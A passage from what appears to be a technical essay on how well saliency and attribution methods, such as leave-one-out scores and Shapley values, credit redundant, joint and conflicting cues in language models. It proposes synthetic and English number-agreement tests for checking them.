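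In all six combinations of model and data, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias, and in four of the six it had the strongest word bias. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that outliers are less reliable. But the measures of disagreement and bias overlap, because if most methods spread their top scores fairly evenly, the one furthest from an even spread will usually also be furthest from the rest. The inference that outliers are less reliable would fail if most methods shared a bias and the outlier did not.

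Another test used real sentences with redundant cues. The models learned to detect whether a text describes a cause, and each positive text contained three sentences that did, so any one could have been enough. The test texts included all six orders of each set of three. If one sentence had the strongest cue regardless of its position, the top score would fall equally often in each position. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence. Both models had F1 scores above 98%, so the bias is not limited to models that failed to learn the task. But BERT itself may have relied more on the last sentence when several carried the same information.

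### A test designed for overlapping cues

A better test would use a model with known redundant, joint and conflicting cues, and report results for each kind separately. One could train a transformer on artificial sentences in which two markers determine the verb, with a different rule for each kind of overlap. The training data should include sentences with only one marker and with neither, so that removing a marker doesn't produce an unfamiliar input. Running the model on all four combinations of markers would show whether it had learned the rule.

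Two of the rules could be the redundant and joint models described earlier, where the output is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For conflicting cues, one marker could add 4 to this difference and the other could subtract 2.

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ for redundant and joint cues, and both are correct by their own definitions. The test should therefore compare each method with the quantity it is meant to measure, and separately measure how well its scores predict the four outputs. The conflicting cues allow a stricter check because their effects are additive, so both definitions give 4 and −2. Adding an irrelevant third word would show whether a method wrongly gives it credit.

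One can run a rough version of this test on existing models in English, because "sheep" has the same form in the singular and the plural. "The sheep" has no plural marking, "These sheep" has it only on the determiner, "The dogs" only on the noun, and "These dogs" on both. All four phrases are normal English. Comparing the logits of "are" and "is" after each phrase would show how far the two markings duplicate each other, although "sheep" and "dogs" also differ in meaning.

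No one appears to have published a complete test of this kind for a language model. The closest designs use logic gates instead of sentences. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) and the related *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) train models on every combination of inputs to AND, OR and XOR gates. The inputs to an AND gate are like joint cues, because all of them are needed, and the inputs to an OR gate are like redundant cues, because any one is enough. The two papers specify which inputs should matter in each case, but not how much credit each input should get. Hao's strings contain redundant, joint and conflicting cues, but the study doesn't report results separately for each kind, and it uses LSTMs with hand-set weights.
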